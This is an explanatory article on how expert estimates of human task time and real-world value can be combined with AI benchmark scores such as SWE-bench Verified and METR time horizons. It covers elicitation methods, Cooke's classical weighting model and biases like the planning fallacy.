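# Combining Expert Judgement with Benchmark Results in Measuring AI

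## What experts estimate and what benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems (language models and agents that run on them). The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts or tasks scored as successful. People who use these results tend to also want to know how hard the tasks would be for a person, how much of the performance would carry over to ordinary work, and how well the next AI system will do. Few direct measurements of these things exist, so researchers ask people with relevant knowledge for estimates. They then have to combine estimates of uncertain quality with scores that look very precise.

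SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a widely used programming benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI system receives a project's code and the text of a real bug report or request, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. The patch then passes or fails automated tests. The AI system Kimi K2 Thinking passes 60.2% of the tasks on the leaderboard in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from the evaluation company Vals AI. That figure doesn't yet help a software team much in deciding whether to use the system on their own bug reports.

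The same page splits the score by how long software developers thought each fix would take a person:

| Developers' estimate for the fix | Tasks | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 78% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 54% | 55% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 19% | 17% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | 60.2% | 60.8% | 97.0% |

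The 60% is an average of four quite different success rates, weighted by the number of tasks in each row. (The 33% in the last row is one task out of three, which is too few to support any conclusion.) With the same abilities, Kimi K2 Thinking would have scored about 37% if half the tasks had come from the second row and half from the third, and 78% if all of them had been quick fixes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the same AI system, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the Verified version, using the best of the open-source agent programs that OpenAI tried. To create the Verified version, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Their objections removed 68.3% of these, mostly because the problem report was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. An easier mix of tasks may account for part of the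 rise, but success rates also rose within the separate difficulty bands, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks from each. Scores also depend on the program that runs the model. On another version of the benchmark, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% with different programs.

An agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on agents inside the company, the success rate without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves AI systems to users. An overall rate for "research tasks" would depend on how many tasks of each kind were included.

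### Three jobs for experts

A success rate alone is also a percentage of the items on a list, with no human unit such as hours of work or level of skill. The time bands in the table, which come from people, supply such a unit.

Experts' first job is to estimate how hard each task is for a person. The developers who screened SWE-bench also estimated how long each fix would take. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced software engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and to choose one of four bands, from "a trivial change adding some assertions to a function" up to an obscure problem that needs substantial research. Nobody was timed making the fixes, but the estimates make the score easier to interpret. Kimi K2 Thinking manages a little over half of the fixes estimated to take such an engineer between 15 minutes and an hour,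 and about a fifth of those estimated to take one to four hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built its best-known measure on the same idea, but it mostly times people instead of relying on estimates. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a human expert would typically take for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

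Human time is an easy unit to understand, but how long a task takes depends on who does it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. "A one-hour task" therefore means little unless we know who was timed. Tasks that take people longer also need not be harder for an AI system to the same degree. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of that time outside that range.

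Experts also judge what a score implies outside the test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether a score of 60% means that an AI system can resolve 60% of real issues. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by AI systems without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, even after METR adjusted for the same maintainers' rejections of some human patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

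Kimi K2 Thinking was not in that study. If the average gap applied to it, a crude subtraction would lower its score from 60% to about 36%, on a scale where the human patches score 100%. METR cautions that each AI system had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, as a human developer normally would, so the gap is little evidence of what the systems could do with feedback. The newest system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind the current leaders.

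The gap between a benchmark score and the consequence experts estimate from it can be much wider than this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which security specialists looked at the hacking exercises an AI system could solve and estimated how likely a criminal group would be to produce working malware with its help.

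The third use of expert judgement is prediction. In an informal poll, METR's staff predicted what the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, assuming METR would still be reporting something comparable by then. Extrapolating from benchmark results also requires judgement, because someone has to choose which trend line to extend. Extending the trend in Kwa and colleagues' full record from 2019 to 2025 gives a time horizon of one working month around mid-2029, while extending only the steeper trend from 2024 onwards gives 2027 or even late 2026. They attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the gap between test tasks and real ones, neither of which they could resolve by resampling their existing data.

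Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these jobs than in others. An evaluator can test an estimate of how long a task takes by paying people to do it, and can check a forecast of a score on a known date. Claims about what a score implies about real-world outcomes are harder to check, especially when the outcome is a rare or unprecedented harm.

### Where measurement runs out

Benchmarks are useful because other people can repeat them. Vals AI gave the AI systems in the table the same 500 tasks, the same tests and the same single tool, a command line. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same overall and in every band, a closer match than any panel of experts would achieve if asked for its opinions twice. This is some evidence that the pattern comes from the tasks and not from chance in a single run.

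A benchmark like this is narrow because it can include only self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and people, that the goal may shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. SWE-bench Verified is a narrow sample even of programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that about 90% of its tasks should take an experienced engineer less than an hour, that nearly half come from a single project, and that half date from 2020 or earlier. All of the code is public, so AI systems have probably been trained on much of it.

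A benchmark also becomes less useful once it saturates. When current AI systems pass nearly all of its tasks, its scores can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new AI systems for this reason. The top three scores on its page are 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, a range of four tasks out of 500. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were faulty, which is a larger share than the leaders now fail. Either that estimate was too high, or AI systems pass some tasks that nobody could reliably solve from the report alone, which they could do if they had seen the published fixes. Saturation also leaves little variation in pass rates for the developers' estimates to explain. In the last column of the table, Claude Opus 5 passes 98% of the shortest fixes and 90% of those in the one-to-four-hour band.

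Time horizons have the same problem, because the method needs tasks that an AI system fails as well as tasks it passes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimate for each AI system shifted somewhat as a result, which shows that this measure also depends on the choice of tasks. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. Lee reports the effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a best value of about 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a sharp acceleration or no acceleration.

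METR has responded by bringing in more human judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks estimated to take humans much longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. No automated test could have made that judgement, and other researchers might have scored the designs higher.

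Experts are worth asking because they can give a view on a month-long project that nobody will pay several people to repeat, on work with no right answer, or on what will happen next year. OpenAI's internal report already sorts research tasks by estimated human time, and puts the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks at 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October. Those figures cover real work that no public benchmark covers, but their accuracy depends on the underlying estimates of time and success.

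### Bias, random error and averages of times

Expert estimates are subject to random error and bias, which have different remedies. Suppose ten developers estimate how long the same fix will take. Some will guess high and others low, for reasons particular to each of them. This random error, or noise, shrinks as more independent estimates are averaged, because the high guesses offset the low ones. But the developers may also share a bias, for instance toward guessing low because they have all just read the finished solution and it looks obvious. Adding more developers with the same bias doesn't reduce it, so a large panel will agree closely on a wrong answer.

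Brand and Denain mention a small test whose results look like bias in the estimates. METR had engineers carry out four of the fixes that OpenAI's developers had estimated would take under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain say that four tasks prove little, and they could not tell how well the engineers knew the code. If the engineers were new to it, part of the gap arises because the developers had a different sort of engineer in mind.

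METR's study gives imperfect evidence of noise in maintainers' judgements. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about borderline work. But every one of these patches had already been accepted once, so disagreement could only lower the rate, and the maintainers also lacked some of their usual checking tools. METR divides the AI systems' acceptance rates by this 68%, which is reasonable provided the maintainers were equally strict with human and AI patches.

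How much each kind of error matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's time horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. The extra uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon of the best AI systems doubles, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, so the growth rate doesn't change. A bias that varies with task length would not cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would create such a bias, but lacked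 the data to test for it.

Errors in time estimates are naturally expressed as factors. An error of 10 minutes makes an estimate useless for a 5-minute task but is minor for a 10-hour one, while an error of a factor of two is about equally bad for both. Researchers therefore put times on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. On this scale, 15 minutes is as far from 1 hour as 1 hour is from 4 hours, since each step multiplies the time by four. OpenAI's bands have their boundaries at these three times. The scale also suits the results, since Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate of AI systems falls along a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time.

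Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean of the successful human attempts as the length of a task. Say three people complete a task in 10, 20 and 160 minutes. The ordinary mean is about 63 minutes, three times what the middle person needed, because the slowest attempt makes up most of the total. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, is about 32 minutes. If the slowest person had needed 320 minutes, the ordinary mean would rise to about 117 minutes and the geometric mean only to 40. A manager planning the hours for a hundred such tasks should still use the ordinary mean, since the total includes the slow attempts. No average corrects for bias, either. If all three people were half as fast as the typical professional, the geometric mean would be twice as long as it should be.

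## How experts are asked how hard a task is

To average how long people take on a task, researchers need people who have done it. For most tasks nobody has paid for that, so researchers ask experts to estimate the time. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting these estimates. The researcher defines the task and the person who would do it, picks the experts, words the question and collects each expert's answer privately. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their answers, and the researcher combines the revised answers into one.

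### The task, the person and the panel

The time a task takes depends heavily on who does it, so experts asked to estimate it need to be told how skilled the person is, how well they know the material, which tools they may use and what counts as finished. OpenAI's instructions to its developers specified the first two. If a question doesn't mention AI assistants, one expert may imagine an engineer using one while another imagines an engineer working alone, and their estimates will differ even if they agree about the task.

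*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that someone could make in principle but not in practice. For a task, the question might be "If a hundred such engineers each did this alone, how long would the middle one take?" This wording also makes clear that if experts give a range, it should be for the middle engineer's time. A range for any one engineer's time should be wider, because engineers differ from one another. Some misunderstandings are discovered only after the experts have answered. Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' answers from their hacking workshop after conversations showed that they had misunderstood the question.

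Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, recommends choosing experts with a relevant background and a good record as estimators. The record matters because technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken gave twenty professionals the specification of a project that their company had already completed in about 2,400 hours. The five software developers estimated 665 hours on average, and the five managers who dealt with clients estimated 1,487. The developers had split the work into more detailed parts, but the researchers suspect that they left some out. This is only suggestive evidence against assuming that whoever knows the code best will give the best estimate, since the study had five people in each of these roles and a single project.

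### What each form of question loses

The simplest method is to ask an expert for one number, their "best guess" of how long the task takes. This doesn't show how unsure the expert is, and "best guess" may mean the most likely time, the median or the mean. A few very slow attempts can make the mean three times the median, so two experts with identical beliefs could give answers that differ by a factor of three.

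Small changes in wording also affect single estimates. In three experiments in Jørgensen's *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*, one group of software professionals first estimated the effort under ideal conditions, with no interruptions and full productivity, and then estimated the most likely effort. Their second estimates tended to be higher and more realistic than those of people asked for the most likely effort straight away. In one of the experiments, another group started with a minimum effort that the work had only a 5% chance of falling below, and this did not have the same effect. Jørgensen's explanation is that people asked for a realistic estimate tend to imagine the work going well unless something makes them notice the difference between ideal and realistic conditions.

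A range question asks for a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true time is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The answers show how uncertain the expert is, but they take longer to give and require some feeling for probability. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes experts who give the same number for two of the percentiles. Someone who answers 10, 10 and 40 minutes implies a 45% chance that the task takes exactly 10 minutes, which they can't have meant. Hanea and Nane also warn against unfamiliar units. Engineers who plan in hours per task will find it harder to answer in tasks per week, although both contain the same information.

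Time buckets, such as OpenAI's four bands, are quick to use and need no statistics, but they don't distinguish between tasks in the same band. A 65-minute task and a 230-minute task both count as "1 to 4 hours". An analyst who needs a number would probably use the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 2 hours, which can be wrong by a factor of two even when the expert chose the right band. The top band has no upper limit, so the analyst would have to make up a number for it.

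Experts can rank tasks by difficulty, or say which of two would take longer, instead of estimating hours. This suits people who judge relative difficulty well but estimate hours poorly. But a ranking doesn't show whether neighbouring tasks differ by five minutes or five days, so someone has to time a few of the tasks to relate the ranking to hours. Comparing every pair also quickly becomes impractical. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified make 124,750, so in a large set each expert can only judge a sample.

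The remaining option is to show the expert several tasks with recorded times and ask where the new one belongs. This gives an estimate in hours that is based on how long real tasks took. But any error in the recorded times carries over into the new estimate, and the expert may stay too close to the times shown. The evidence that records help is mixed. Jørgensen cites an experiment by Walkerden and Jeffery in which students estimated 19 projects, and the most accurate method was to have a person pick a similar past project and then scale its effort by size. He also cites a study of 14 student projects by Ohlsson, Wohlin and colleagues, in which teams with data on earlier projects estimated no better than teams without it. Most estimators already reason from past tasks, but from memory. In a survey at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 83% relied mainly on informal analogy and 4% on analogy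 with documented projects.

### Ranges that are too narrow

If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten will contain the true value. In software work the share is far lower. Jørgensen and colleagues searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for ranges they could compare with the hours actually spent. About 30% of the projects had used ranges for individual activities, and only three had logged hours in a way that allowed the comparison. In those three, the ranges contained the true effort for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities. These ranges had no stated percentage, but the developers were supposed to choose limits that the work was very unlikely to fall outside. Thirteen student teams gave explicit 90% ranges, and on average 62% of these contained the true value. The students may have done better than the professionals because their course had taught them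 about overconfidence and nobody expected them to know much about the work.

The twenty professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project did worse still. All of their best estimates were too low, and only two of their twenty 90% ranges included 2,400 hours. This was a single project, and repeating it might have taken less time, although its leader recalled no exceptional problems.

Asking for more confidence may not produce a wider range. The same researchers asked 105 programming students, in four groups, to estimate one task with a 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% range. The median width (the high value minus the low value, divided by the best estimate) was 0.8 in the 50% group and 0.7 in each of the others. If the 50% group's ranges were right and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the median width in the 99% group should have been about 3.1. Each student saw only one confidence level, and most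 would probably have given wider ranges for 99% than for 50% if asked for both. Still, the confidence level that an analyst reports with a range may have had almost no effect on the range the expert gave.

The cause is partly social. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like incompetence and be useless to the project manager. An analyst could widen the ranges afterwards, but the correction needed is large. In one of the three industrial projects, the average width would have had to rise from 0.35 to about 3.0 for the ranges to contain 90% of the outcomes. For a task estimated at 10 hours, a range of that width might run from 2 to 32 hours, which is probably an honest description of what the team knew.

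### Private estimates, discussion and revision

Experts give their first estimates privately so that the most senior or most talkative person doesn't set the number for everybody. The Delphi method keeps them apart throughout. A facilitator sends out a questionnaire, returns an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and asks everyone to answer again, usually until the answers stop changing much. Experts can learn about obstacles that others have thought of without learning who raised them. But people may move their estimates towards the middle of the group's simply because it is the middle, and the resulting agreement can look like evidence that the estimate is right.

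The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds discussion and does not aim for agreement. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes the steps. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts, who first investigate the question and clarify its meaning. Each expert then privately gives a best estimate and a range, and sees how they compare with the others'. After a discussion led by a facilitator, the experts privately estimate again, and the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. The discussion is meant to clear up different readings of the question and share evidence, so the experts may disagree as much at the end as they did at the start. IDEA often uses a four-step question, which asks for a low value, a high value, a best guess and then how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. This lets experts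 choose a range they are comfortable with and set their own confidence level, which seems sensible given how little attention the students paid to a level someone else had set.

The time experts are given to judge each task varies a great deal. In their two-hour workshop, Murray and colleagues allowed 7.5 minutes per task for reading and a private estimate, 5 for discussion and 2.5 for revision. That is very little time to judge a task that takes a fast human team several hours.

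Discussion helped somewhat in the software experiment. After the twenty professionals had estimated alone, Jørgensen and colleagues put them into five teams of four. Two of the five team ranges contained the true effort, compared with two of the twenty individual ranges. The team ranges were no wider, but the average best estimate rose from 1,088 hours to 1,548, perhaps because each team included someone who remembered work that the developers had left out. In other groups, a confident person may lead everyone the wrong way, which is why Hanea and Nane list dominant personalities and group biases as drawbacks of putting experts in one room.

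No single protocol for eliciting expert judgement has become standard. ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares five in its healthcare guidance, including Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework (SHELF), in which a group agrees on one shared distribution through discussion. AI researchers have less guidance, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) lists the choice of elicitation method among the field's open questions.

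### Combining ranges

Single estimates of time can go into a geometric mean. Ranges need more care, because averaging their ends gives a misleading result. Suppose one expert says that a task takes 5 to 20 minutes and another says 5 to 20 hours. The geometric means of the low and high ends give a range of about 39 minutes to 2.6 hours, which both experts consider very unlikely. The alternative is to average probabilities. For any given time, the analyst takes the chance that each expert assigns to the task being finished by then, and averages those chances. Half of the combined belief then lies around minutes and half around hours, so the disagreement stays visible. (With a gap this large the analyst should first check that the two experts have the same task in mind.)

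The choice of averaging method makes a measurable difference. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. In 18 of the panels, averaging the ends of the experts' ranges produced ranges so overconfident that they failed a standard statistical test at the 5% level. The method also affects single predictions. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their averaged distributions was close to 200, because a few very high guesses affected it much less.

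### Cooke's classical model

Equal averaging gives every expert the same weight, even though some judge better than others. Of 530 experts in the panels that Cooke and colleagues collected, about three quarters gave ranges that a statistical test of calibration would reject. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For task difficulty, the analyst could use tasks that people have already been timed on. An examination board could similarly check how well its examiners judge difficulty by asking them about old questions whose pass rates it has on file.

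Each expert gets two scores. The first, calibration, measures whether the true values fall where the expert's percentiles imply that they should. Three percentiles divide the possible times into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the mismatch is

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfectly honest ranges would show at least this much mismatch by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

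The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's beliefs with an even spread over a common scale. For each question it equals Σ p ln(p/b), where b is the share of the scale that each interval covers, and the analyst averages the score over the questions. By default the scale is just wide enough to include every expert's figures and the true value, with 10% added at each end.

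For example, three engineers might estimate ten tasks with known times. Their middle estimates are identical, with five true times below and five above, and only the widths of their ranges differ. Engineer A's ranges run from half to double the middle estimate. One true time falls below its range, four fall in the lower part, four in the upper part and one above. The mismatch is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.89), or about 0.89, and chance alone would produce a mismatch at least that large 83% of the time. Informativeness is measured here on a common logarithmic scale from a tenth of the middle estimate to ten times it. Each of A's two inner intervals holds 45% of the belief and covers 15% of the scale, while each outer interval holds 5% and covers 35%. A's informativeness is therefore 0.9 ln(0.45/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.35), or about 0.79.

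| Engineer | Range, as a multiple of the middle estimate | True times in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 84% |
| B | 0.83 to 1.2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.97 | 0.004 | 0% |
| C | 0.25 to 4 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 16% |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, except that experts with a calibration score below a cutoff, here 0.05, get no weight. In real applications, the software picks the cutoff that gives the combined judgement the highest product of the two scores on the calibration questions. B's ranges are the most informative by far but miss six times out of ten, and B would get less than 1% of the weight even without a cutoff. Calibration typically affects the weights more than informativeness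 does, because calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude between experts and informativeness scores only by small factors. C never misses, but gets a lower weight because C's ranges are very wide.

The weights then apply to a new task. If A gives a 50% chance that the task takes less than an hour and C gives 5%, the combined chance is 0.84 × 50% + 0.16 × 5%, or about 43%.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

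Weights fitted to a set of questions will look good on those questions. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 panels when tested on the same questions used to set them. For a harder test, they set the weights with 80% of each panel's calibration questions and scored the combinations on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the harder test to 49 panels. Performance weights won in 42 of them, and the product of the two scores was on average 1.63 times as high as with equal weights.

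Most of the advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, so equal weights were slightly better at giving ranges that contain the true answer. An honest expert would average 0.5, and both figures are acceptable. But the method also uses the product to set its weights, and someone who mainly fears overconfidence could choose equal weights based on the same results.

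Other researchers have had less favourable results. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one calibration question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the set to 40.

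Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is an unfair test of performance weights. In his example, two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin then lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a correct combined chance of 50%. If one tails result is removed, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the removed tails only a 32% chance. Removing a head shifts the weight towards the other expert in the same way, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the removed result the lower chance. The argument looks right for a small set of questions. Holding out 20% of the questions should reduce the problem, though with ten questions it leaves only two to test on.

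Having so few calibration questions makes the weights unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues found that eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and seven of these swung between none and all of the weight depending on which questions were held out. The tests therefore support weighting by performance as a general policy more than the weights in any one study. In a panel from San Diego, however, performance weights did worse at every split size.

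Another test avoids splitting the questions. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts may be effectively interchangeable in about a fifth of panels. The results are good evidence that some people are persistently better at giving ranges, at least within one sitting.

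For single predictions, the weighting matters less. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the middle, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. Most of the gain comes from asking for ranges and averaging probabilities, and performance weights reduce the remaining error by about an eighth. That figure may overstate their benefit, since the comparison appears to use weights fitted to the same questions.

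A researcher who wanted such weights for estimates of task length would need more timed tasks than the four fixes that METR paid engineers to repeat, since the 33 panels each used between 7 and 17 calibration questions. Hanea and Nane add that the calibration questions should have the same format as the real ones and come from the same field, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. This is hard to arrange for long tasks, because nearly all the tasks that researchers can afford to time are short, and an engineer who gives excellent ranges for one-hour bug fixes may not do so for month-long projects.

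## Biases in expert estimates of task time

Choosing and weighting experts carefully does little to correct an error that nearly all of them share, and psychologists and software researchers have found several such errors in time estimates. Most of the evidence comes from people predicting how long their own work will take. Someone who labels benchmark tasks instead estimates how long an imaginary person would take, so some of the findings may not apply to benchmark labels.

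### The planning fallacy

People often expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that similar projects have usually run late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy and blamed it on the information people attend to. Someone who takes what they call an internal approach thinks about the project itself: its parts, the order of the work and the difficulties that come to mind. Someone who takes an external approach asks how long projects of this kind usually last. (Later authors mostly call these the inside view and the outside view.)

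The internal approach tends to give estimates that are too short, because a project finishes on time only if none of its possible delays happens. If there are ten possible delays, each with an independent 5% chance, none seems worth planning for, but the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky say that adding slack rarely corrects for this, because people start from the original figure and stay too close to it. They also doubt that wishful thinking is the whole explanation, since people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. However, they had little direct evidence on planning. They cite a study of engineers who predicted how long power station repairs would take, and otherwise rely on the well-known habits of scientists and writers.

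In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when each would submit it. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses actually came in.

| Question | Average answer, in days from the call | Students who finished by their own date |
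|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

Half the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer. But the students' best estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so those who named a later date generally finished later. Biased estimates can therefore be far off in absolute terms and still give a mostly correct ranking.

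In another of their studies, students said their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about things that might go wrong. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's explanation. Students also seem to have believed their predictions. In a study of everyday tasks, students were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, but only 37% did. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

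All of these are predictions of a completion date, so they are weak evidence of how well the students could have estimated the hours of work. A thesis finished after 55 days hasn't taken 55 days of work, and the students may have misjudged when they would get round to it more than how long it would take. Those with a deadline for an academic project predicted they would finish in 5.9 days on average, had 12.9 days available and took 11.0. Their finishing times followed the deadlines closely, but their predictions hardly did.

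*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviews research on predictions of working time and notes that many studies fail to distinguish working time from delivery dates. Studies in engineering and management reported underestimation more often than overestimation, but studies in psychology did not. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) puts the average error at 20 to 30%, counting errors in both directions. It gives a median overrun of about 20% for software projects of at least 100 hours, but reports that estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or too high.

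There are two possible explanations for why people underestimate task time more outside the laboratory than in it. First, laboratory tasks are short and contain few surprises, so a plan that ignores surprises works well enough. Second, outside the laboratory, people are more likely to start a project if they have underestimated it. An overestimate may stop the project from happening, and then nobody discovers the error. This second effect should be absent from benchmark labels, because annotators rate every task on the list whether or not anyone would have chosen to do it. But the tasks still contain surprises, at least in benchmarks built from real bug reports.

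### Estimating another person's work

An annotator has no deadline, no wish to finish soon and no other commitments to forget about, so much of what caused the thesis students' errors is absent. But an annotator who reads a bug report and thinks through the fix step by step is still taking the internal approach, and can overlook the same obstacles as the person who would write the fix.

The evidence on whether outsiders do better is mixed. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish an assignment, the observers made more use of past experience and overestimated the times. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study of teams building a Lego model in which outsiders, students from another university, underestimated the times. Two-person teams predicted 23 minutes of total work and needed 36, and four-person teams predicted 30 and needed 53. The work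 overran the outsiders' predictions by 45% for the two-person teams, slightly less than the builders' own 55%, but by 140% for the four-person teams, compared with the builders' 75%. When asked about their predictions, the outsiders seemed to have thought more about the benefits of cooperation than the effort of coordinating people. I can only guess why the two studies differ, but most students know from experience that other students finish late, and few know how much time four people lose by getting in each other's way.

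An annotator's own skill can also bias estimates. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with the most expertise predicted less accurately than those with less, and techniques meant to correct their underestimates helped them little. This is probably because experts no longer notice the steps where beginners get stuck. Benchmark questions usually describe a skilled person rather than a novice, so the effect should be smaller, but it won't disappear if the imagined engineer is new to the code and the annotator is not. A maintainer who judged by personal experience could be wrong by as large a factor as that by which METR's contractors were slower than the maintainers of its code.

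### Memories of past work

Kahneman and Tversky assume that people have useful information about past cases but neglect it. *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events* (Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie, 2005) proposes instead that people do use their memories, but remember tasks as having been shorter than they were. Reminding people of past cases should help if they neglect them, but if they misremember how long tasks took, they need recorded times.

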